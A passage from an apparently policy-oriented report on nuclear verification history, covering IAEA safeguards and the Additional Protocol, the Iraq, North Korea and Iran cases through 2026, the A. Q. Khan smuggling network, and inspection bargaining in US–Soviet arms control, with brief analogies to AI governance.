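Closing the balance more often also makes a rapid theft easier to detect. About 154 kilograms of plutonium pass through the plant above each week. With the same 1 percent uncertainty, the detectable loss over one week falls to about 5 kilograms, which is less than a significant quantity. Anyone who took 8 kilograms in a single week would very probably set off the alarm.

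A full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, however, so operators who want weekly balances must estimate what is inside the running equipment. The balances are only as accurate as those estimates. A thief could also take about 150 grams a week, far below the weekly threshold, and have enough for a bomb within a year. Adding up the weekly results would reduce the effect of random errors, which partly cancel out, but if an instrument always reads 1 percent too high, the error over a year is again 80 kilograms.

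Accounting for nuclear material can fall far short in practice, as it did at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. In 2001 its operator and the European safeguards agency announced that frequent accounting there was fully operational. In 2005 the operator revealed that a broken pipe had spilled solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and that nobody had noticed for eight months. Safeguards staff were at least the first to see that something was wrong, since several safety indicators were not working.

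Yet Baker finds no known attempt by a state to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The poor statistics may matter less than they seem, because a government planning a diversion would also have to deal with cameras, surprise visits and employees who might talk. Building a secret plant that inspectors never visited would probably be easier.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

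Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared while it worked towards a bomb elsewhere. After the Gulf War of 1991, special UN teams uncovered the programme and destroyed it.

The IAEA's inspectors had been doing the job governments gave them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, they made routine visits only to agreed points in declared plants. To go anywhere else, they needed a special inspection, which meant consulting the government they suspected and getting its agreement.

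In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2. Some of the resulting measures needed no new legal authority. For example, inspectors could wipe a cloth over surfaces at sites they already visited and have a laboratory look for particles of nuclear material that should not be there. The others went into the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that each state may accept or refuse.

A state with a protocol in force must report much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the workshops where it makes centrifuges. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. The state may shield commercial secrets during a visit. If it cannot give access to a place, it must try to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. Robichaud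 counted 140 states with a protocol in force.

Inspectors still have to know where to look, and Baker concludes that for this the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. The protocol lets inspectors follow up on these tips by going to the place and collecting evidence that other governments will believe. But an international body then relies on the secret services of a few powerful members, and some governments will always suspect it of working for those members.

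Baker, who studied this record for lessons about AI treaties, found that under comprehensive agreements alone, the IAEA failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and suspicious purchases by South Korea. All of these programmes ended or came to light before they produced a bomb. Baker knows of no major failure where the protocol was also in force. But this stronger system has faced only one known test, in Iran, where inspectors established that undeclared work had taken place but not what it was. One success is weak evidence that the system works, and any cheating that went undetected would be missing from the record.

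The protocol may also have weakened the older checks. Once the IAEA concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may inspect the declared plants less thoroughly. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes both that inspectors can find every secret plant and that nobody can send the material to a second country for processing. The IAEA is at least slow to draw that conclusion. In 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

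### North Korea leaves and South Africa joins

Inspectors did catch North Korea giving a false account of its plutonium. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and so perhaps had more plutonium than it declared. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

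North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the treaty one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal and claimed that it had to give only one more day of notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Verification had worked, since inspectors raised the alarm thirteen years before the test, but the other governments could not agree on anything that would make North Korea stop.

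South Africa built six warheads outside the treaty, dismantled them after 1989 and joined in 1991. In 1993 its government admitted that the weapons had existed and invited inspectors to go wherever they wished. The inspectors had to work out from old operating records how much highly enriched uranium the country had made, and whether all of it was still there. This meant applying the balance equation to many years of production at a plant whose operators had not kept their records for an outside auditor. The IAEA found no sign that anything was missing, a conclusion it could reach largely because the government wanted to be believed.

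### Iran in late 2026

Iran has been a party to the treaty from the beginning and denies that it wants a bomb. It secretly built enrichment facilities, whose existence became public in 2002. In 2015 it agreed with six other governments to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to give inspectors wider access. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level. This stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of U-235, or about ten significant quantities, and Iran had already done most of the work needed to enrich it to 90 percent.

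On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attacks, which hit several nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

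Inspectors have still not returned to most of the sites. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it had access only to the Bushehr power plant and could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency does not know where the 440 kilograms are, or exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in twenty years.

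The two sides disagree about whether Iran may set conditions for fully resuming inspections. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Iran, Russia and China answered that inspections could resume fully only once the attacks and threats had stopped and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones.

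The accounting had worked reasonably well until the war. Inspectors knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had, and the board could act on their reports. But Iran could produce that uranium openly because Article IV sets no limit on enrichment. The bombing damaged the plants, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of the stockpile, a serious loss for anyone worried about a hidden bomb programme. Other governments may conclude that declaring a plant helps an enemy target it, a worry Soviet officials also had about the Baruch Plan's geologists.

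### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

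Kennedy's number looks less mistaken as a count of countries able to build a bomb. Robichaud estimates in Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some of that ability as a hedge. Most forecasters wrongly expected that countries able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to, but many have since.

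The treaty did not achieve this by itself. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, and six states with weapons programmes (Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa) stayed outside it. India's test in 1974 frightened the main exporters into agreeing on which items they would sell only under safeguards. Treaty membership rose from 46 to 91 by 1975. The CIA then listed ten more countries that might go nuclear, but only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea did. They did so despite the export controls, and Pakistan's programme became the source of a black market.

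### Why so few countries built the bomb

The treaty, the alliances, pressure from the superpowers and a lack of interest could each explain the low number. A list made before the treaty existed provides a rough test of these explanations. Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973.

| Country | Built a bomb? | Protector | Joined the NPT |
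|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, tested in 1964 | Soviet Union, until they fell out | 1992 |
| Israel | Yes, secretly, in 1967 | No formal guarantee | Never |
| India | Yes, tested in 1974 | No formal guarantee | Never |
| South Africa | Yes, later dismantled | None | 1991 |
| Sweden | No | None (neutral) | 1970 |
| Australia | No | United States | 1973 |
| West Germany | No | United States, through NATO | 1975 |
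| Japan | No | United States | 1976 |

The list fits well with the idea that alliances keep countries from building a bomb. The three countries under American protection did not build one, while four of the five without a dependable protector did. But Britain and France were also American allies, and both built bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union expected allies to give up nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection, so it is hard to say how much of the allies' restraint came from reassurance and how much from pressure.

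Treaty membership fits the list even better, but that may be because countries that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out. It is fairer to compare only states that tried to get one. Baker cites a dataset from Harvard's Belfer Center in which seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were parties to the treaty. None acquired them as a member, though North Korea did after leaving. Of the six programmes that Robichaud lists outside the treaty, four produced a bomb, one of them before the treaty opened for signature.

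Membership therefore seems to have made weapons programmes less likely to succeed, but the numbers are tiny and the two groups differed in other ways. Inspectors were also not responsible for every failure among members. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and only a war exposed what remained of Iraq's programme. Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments, although the fear of them may have discouraged others from starting.

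Lack of interest probably explains why most countries never had a serious nuclear weapons programme, but it less easily explains the restraint of industrial states. From the 1950s about a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons. Their interest faded partly because of what other countries did. A government has less need of the bomb if it believes its neighbours will stay without one, and inspections make that easier to believe. Latin American governments went further with a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region, which all 33 countries there eventually signed.

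Robichaud suspects the most important cause may have been the shared belief that respectable states do not acquire nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but the belief's effect is hard to separate from the other causes, because the treaty helped to create the belief and the alliances made it easier for states to act on it. The treaty probably helped most by keeping governments to a decision that most of them already favoured.

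### The charge of inequality and the failed conference of 2026

Many governments have complained from the start that the treaty divides the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. The inspections are also unequal. Members without nuclear weapons must open all their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes how the five nuclear-weapon states offer facilities voluntarily, the IAEA selects some of them, and the state may later withdraw material.

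The five have also been slow to keep their side of the bargain. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Both later made deep cuts, but none of the five has set a date for giving up its arsenal. The other members lost the chance to make the treaty's renewal depend on progress toward disarmament when they extended it indefinitely in 1995.

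Defenders of the treaty usually reply that it is still worth having for the weaker states. They argue that Pakistan's neighbours gain nothing from American disarmament if a regional rival builds a bomb, and that a world with thirty nuclear powers would be more dangerous for everyone. Only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving the treaty, which gives this argument some support. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, thinks it wrong to assume that non-proliferation will last without disarmament. She may be right about the future, because members can weaken the treaty without leaving it, for instance by refusing the Additional Protocol or staying close to being able to build a bomb.

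The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May and, like those of 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed document. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

The immediate obstacle was a sentence in the eight-page draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the draft to the members.

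The disarmament section had already lost much of its content by then. The first draft had mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to the expired treaty on American and Russian arsenals, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. All three were removed or weakened. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states, otherwise at odds, working together to remove specific commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their resistance, along with the war in Iran.

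The failure changed no country's legal obligations, and the inspections do not depend on a conference document. Delegates still expressed general support for the treaty, and most of them blocked an American attempt to delete the passage supporting a nuclear test ban. But Viet called a third failure disastrous for the regime, and the American delegate wondered aloud whether the review conferences had become irrelevant. The next conference is due in 2031.

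## The Khan network and the spread of centrifuge technology

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian work. The United States had provided the reactor's heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion.

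The main exporting countries wanted more than promises, so in 1974 they issued a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Asterisk traces to meetings of a "London Club" that began the same year, added voluntary guidelines on sensitive exports. Each member has to write the guidelines into its own law and decide which licences to grant, and companies in countries outside the group can ignore them. The early lists also covered only nuclear material, nuclear plants and equipment specially designed for them, so a buyer could still order ordinary industrial parts and assemble them at home.

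### From a Dutch laboratory to Pakistan

American officials had long known that centrifuges would be hard to control. An early Union Carbide study, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. It found that even a relatively undeveloped country could build one, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

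Pakistan got that help from Urenco, an enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch laboratory under contract to Urenco's Dutch partner. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that he gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974. He went home at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. The Dutch government's inquiry into what he had taken lasted until 1980.

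American pressure on other countries not to help Pakistan with reprocessing may have pushed it towards enrichment. Pakistan could not make many of the centrifuge parts itself, so it sent buying agents to its embassies. The agents ordered parts, materials and machine tools separately, and many of these goods were on no control list. In 1978 a member of the British parliament asked about electrical equipment that a British firm was supplying to the project. Britain then restricted exports of the equipment, but the first batch had already left.

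### Selling to Iran and North Korea

By the mid-1980s Khan and his suppliers were offering centrifuge technology to other countries. Much of what outsiders know about the sales comes from Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who met Khan through a contract to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), issued in Malaysia, summarises what Tahir told investigators. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran for about $3 million. The cash arrived in two briefcases, and Khan's associates kept it in a Dubai apartment where Khan stayed. The police described a network of middlemen with no rigid hierarchy, several of whom had known Khan since the 1980s or earlier.

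This account should be read with some caution, because Tahir had good reason to play down his own part and the police were also investigating a company that belonged to the Malaysian prime minister's son. Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested* reports that they cleared the company.

North Korea made better use of its purchases than the other customers did. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that North Korea chose the better of two Pakistani designs and was probably making its own parts by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did little to speed up that test.

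### What Libya ordered

Khan first offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984. Libya was a party to the NPT, but it turned him down because it did not have the people or the industry to use the technology. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes what followed. Libya agreed to a purchase in 1991, received some drawings and parts, and thought them poor value. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya over attacks on airliners. Much of the equipment then stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and took some of it.

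Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two machines of a more advanced type, then ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000. The deal included all the equipment needed to run the machines. Libya also bought a workshop for making parts, and discussed buying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. It received only about two tonnes. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied documents on how to design and make a bomb.

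Investigators never established where the uranium came from. According to the Arms Control Association, American and British intelligence officials pointed to Pakistan, while the IAEA also had uncorroborated information about North Korea. The agency later traced the route of the cylinders but not their origin.

Companies and individuals in 13 countries supplied the Libyan programme, including Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, Japan and South Africa. Khan's associates acted as general contractors, dividing the work so that few suppliers could see its purpose. Many parts came from Scope, a Malaysian engineering firm with a permanent staff of about 30. Tahir brought the firm an order worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time), supposedly for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, supervised the work. He took back each drawing when the staff had finished the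 part, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and removed the hard disk from his computer when he left.

Scope sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Scope's records did not mention Libya. Tinner had earlier redirected a consignment from one Dubai company to another. Only Tahir and Tinner were thought to know about the onward journey.

### The seizure of the *BBC China*

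American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and Montgomery writes that they tracked the Malaysian parts from the factory. When the parts were about to leave the Gulf on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, the agencies alerted the German authorities. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that an American warship escorted the vessel to port after contact with its owner. On 4 October 2003, officials removed five containers from the ship in the Italian port of Taranto. The containers held about 25,000 aluminium parts, including 2,208 casings, which were enough for roughly a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered.

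The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that officials searching the ship missed one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya the following March. Tahir said that a Turkish supplier's goods on the same ship also got through, and that he sent another shipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks later.

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. It had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure probably hastened a decision the government was already considering.

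IAEA inspectors found that parts for Libya's largest purchase, the advanced centrifuges, were still in unopened boxes. The network had delivered none of the rotating parts, without which the machines could not work. Libya had tested a few of the older machines but had not completed any of the linked groups needed for enrichment, and it had enriched no uranium. The inspectors were surprised to find no sign that anyone had worked on the bomb documents, given how much effort Libya had put into enrichment.

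Libya's centrifuges and their parts went to the United States between January and March 2004. Some other goods that Libya had ordered were still missing, and officials in Washington feared that someone else had them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*.

### How the technology leaked

The theft began when a failure of Dutch security let a contractor's employee see designs that he could take to another country. Later, European engineers and businessmen sold the network their contacts and experience. Export lists did little to stop people from selling advice, and some countries had no law against brokering such a deal. Malaysian officials repeatedly said that Tahir had apparently broken no regulations. The police then arrested him under a security law that, according to Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*, allows detention without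 trial.

The Security Council tried to close this gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to punish anyone who helps them. States must also control exports, transit and brokering. The resolution binds countries that never joined the NPT, including Pakistan, but it leaves each government to write and enforce its own laws. Malaysia passed a comprehensive law on strategic trade in 2010.

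Stolen documents were harder to contain because people could copy them. Libya had compact disks with full sets of centrifuge drawings and manuals. In 2008 the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. Some members of the network had bomb documents that were more up to date than a related document inspectors had found in Iran. The Swiss government destroyed files from the Tinner family's collection, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed. The same problem arises with published AI models.

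Many of the parts were legal to sell. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the seized goods could not say with confidence that the parts were for centrifuges, so a customs officer would have had little chance of recognising them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had already added a list of dual-use goods in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. David Albright, who had worked with the IAEA in Iraq, told a Wilson Center audience that a German company had been a key supplier to that programme.

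In 2004 the group agreed on a "catch-all" rule that requires exporters to get a licence even for unlisted goods if they know, or their government warns them, that the goods may be for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule is a sensible addition to the lists, but it would not have stopped Scope's managers if, as the police concluded, they believed they were making parts for the oil industry.

Trading through Dubai offered a way around controls on the final destination, because a supplier could truthfully declare a sale to a trading company there and middlemen could then send the goods anywhere. Smugglers of AI chips use intermediaries in much the same way. In May 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to stop suspicious cargoes, and an American official said that the seizure of the *BBC China* showed its value. The evidence for this is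 thin, because the initiative was only a few months old and the interception depended on years of intelligence work and the cooperation of the ship's owner. The initiative also gives its members no new legal right to board ships on the high seas.

Governments' tolerance of the network was the hardest problem to fix. Montgomery describes little or no Pakistani oversight of Khan. Tahir said Khan told him that uranium and centrifuges had been flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. If so, Pakistani officials were either complicit or remarkably inattentive. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan. But in 2005 it gave the IAEA centrifuge parts, which helped the agency trace the contamination on Libya's equipment.

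Other governments had also tolerated Pakistan's enrichment programme or the network's sales. The United States cut aid to Pakistan over the programme in 1979, then resumed it when it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Intelligence agencies later let the network operate for about three years after they learned of its sales to Libya. This gave them time to identify more of its members, but it also let the network deliver more equipment. Resolution 1540 does not solve this problem, because it relies on the same governments to police their own citizens.

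### Why the designs were not enough

Libya failed even though it had drawings, manuals, sample machines and plenty of money. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), offers an explanation for such failures. People who do difficult technical work rely partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that they cannot fully put into words, equations or diagrams. A buyer has to learn this from experienced people or develop it again through practice.

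Their evidence concerns bombs rather than centrifuges. In the version of the study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they recount that Oppenheimer expected about six people to solve the theoretical problems of the first bomb. His laboratory at Los Alamos ended up with a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because of practical difficulties that the physicists had not foreseen. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to build a copy. Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly had a proven Chinese design but needed several years to master it.

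These cases support the argument but do not prove it. Most countries had to produce fissile material while they designed the bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is some evidence against the theory. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that engineers can learn some of the skills in civilian industry, and that modern machines can replace others. But Iraq bought a lot of modern equipment and still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff.

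Khan's customers had similar trouble with centrifuges.

| Country | Khan's help began | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | Took about six years to complete a centrifuge design |
| Iran | Mid-1980s | Announced its first enriched uranium in 2006 |
| North Korea | Late 1990s | Probably made its own centrifuge parts by 2009 |
| Libya | 1991 | Had enriched no uranium by the end of 2003 |

Libya's difficulties began before Khan's deliveries. A foreign expert worked with its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. The network later arranged courses in several countries on subjects such as welding and quality control, but Libya told the IAEA that its staff had received no practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used a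 complete weapons complex if Khan had delivered one.

Montgomery even argues that the network slowed proliferation. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned, and his customers inherited its faults and received used and broken parts. They also all bought similar equipment, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. Montgomery cites an estimate that countries developing simpler centrifuges on their own took two years on average, while Pakistan took six. This comparison may be misleading because, as Montgomery acknowledges, countries that look for outside help are often the least able to do the work themselves, so they might have been slow with any design.

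The two-year estimate comes from R. Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser. Kemp (2014) draws a less comforting conclusion from it in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, arguing that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. If he is right, export controls can do little to stop a patient government that develops its own skills, and other countries should pay more attention to why such a government wants a bomb.

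Even if Kemp is right, the controls still have some use, since Khan's customers chose to buy centrifuge technology rather than start from scratch. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" that gives diplomacy and sanctions time to work. In Libya, the delay lasted long enough for the government to change its mind. But Iran kept working on its centrifuges and eventually built up a stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

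## Verified limits between the United States and Russia

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and their most visible disagreement was over the number of on-site inspections each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three, and the United States wanted seven. Unlike the controls on the spread of the bomb, a test ban would have limited the countries that already had it, and the two rivals meant to check on each other directly.

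### Three inspections or seven

Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect an explosion in the atmosphere or the ocean. Underground tests were harder to identify because small ones could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. In an oral history from the diplomatic archive ADST (2016), an American participant explained that inspections were for investigating a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph". The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the American government believed the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

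The two sides had bargained for years over the number of inspections. A chronology in Time records that in August 1960 the United States wanted 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". It later offered two or three again, while the United States lowered its demand to ten and then seven.

An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calls each of the two numbers a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number came from a seismologist. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

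A simple calculation shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year in the Soviet Union and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 3 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 7 percent chance. If ten were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 27 percent with three inspections and 53 percent with seven. Inspectors could improve these odds by visiting the most suspicious sites, but whether a 53 percent chance would deter Soviet leaders still depended on how much they feared exposure.

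In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections but also stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban, the Arms Control Association recounts. The negotiators then left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspection, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two rivals went on developing warheads with underground tests until the early 1990s.

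### How much inspection a country can bear

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) base a general theory of arms control on the fear that inspectors will spy. They ask why two rivals fail to agree on limits when arming often leaves both poorer, with the same balance of power they could have had by agreement. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because either rival could let the other's inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors looking for a banned weapon will also see other things, such as weak defences, good targets and the design of permitted weapons.

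In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period a secret programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success gains the cheat *G*. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. Either success or detection ends the deal, and the cheat then loses *S*, the most that the watcher could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside the discount that both states apply to later gains, cheating does not pay if

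[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 0.5 and the programme has a 10 percent chance of success. The right-hand side is then 2.5, so the chance of losing the deal must be at least 25 percent, and the watcher needs to detect an unfinished programme about 17 percent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to 44 percent. A bigger prize also calls for closer monitoring. A ban on all nuclear weapons would therefore be harder to verify than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter most when nobody else has any.

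The formula gives the least transparency that the watcher needs. There is also a most that the other state can bear, because the watcher learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and the inspected state, foreseeing this, refuses to open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only if

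least transparency needed ≤ most transparency bearable.

If satellites and spies already provide the necessary transparency, the two states can do without inspectors.

Whether states can agree on verified limits depends on what they want to limit and what else is nearby. Plants that make fissile material are large, few and slow. But turning the material into weapons is quick, takes little space and resembles work on conventional explosives, so inspectors would have to search many military bases. Inspectors would also learn more in a secretive country than in one where the press already reports most of what they would see.

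Coe and Vaynman find this pattern both before and after the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly to keep France from learning that British stocks of war material were dangerously low. In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to sensitive sites. American officials took this as a sign of guilt before the United States invaded in 2003.

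The theory is persuasive, but it is hard to measure how dangerous an inspection would be without looking at whether the government accepted it. A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can always cite spying as its reason for refusing. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also judges that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad.

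### What satellites could count

The agreements between the two powers became more intrusive over time, with one exception in 2002. In the table, "strategic" weapons are those that can reach the other country's homeland.

| Agreement | Main limits | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | A five-year freeze on missile launchers (roughly 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet ones on land); two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites and other national intelligence |
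| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Resident inspectors, short-notice visits and neutron measurements |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 strategic warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Data exchange and on-site inspections |
| SORT, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each | None of its own |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Data exchange, notifications and up to 18 inspections a year |

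Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. The similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded eight years later, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. A missile silo is a large hole with a concrete lid and takes months to build, so each side could count the other's from space. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

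Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Under SALT I, both countries replaced single-warhead missiles with ones that carried several, so the number of strategic warheads grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limits. To deal with this, a second agreement in 1979 counted every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if the country had tested that type with them. The US Senate never approved the agreement, but both sides broadly kept to it until 1986.

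### Resident inspectors and a neutron count

The Soviet SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe, was harder to count because it travelled on a truck that could move at night. In the first round of negotiations on such missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories, which held secrets about radar and stealth aircraft. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

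In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to just one missile factory. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence for their theory, because the two sides reached a deal once both thought inspections were less dangerous. But Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted an agreement more than earlier Soviet leaders had, which may have made the risk look smaller.

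The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave the two countries three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692, about two thirds of them Soviet. In those three years each side used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections, according to an official history reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. A team of up to ten people had to reach the chosen site within nine hours and finish within a day.

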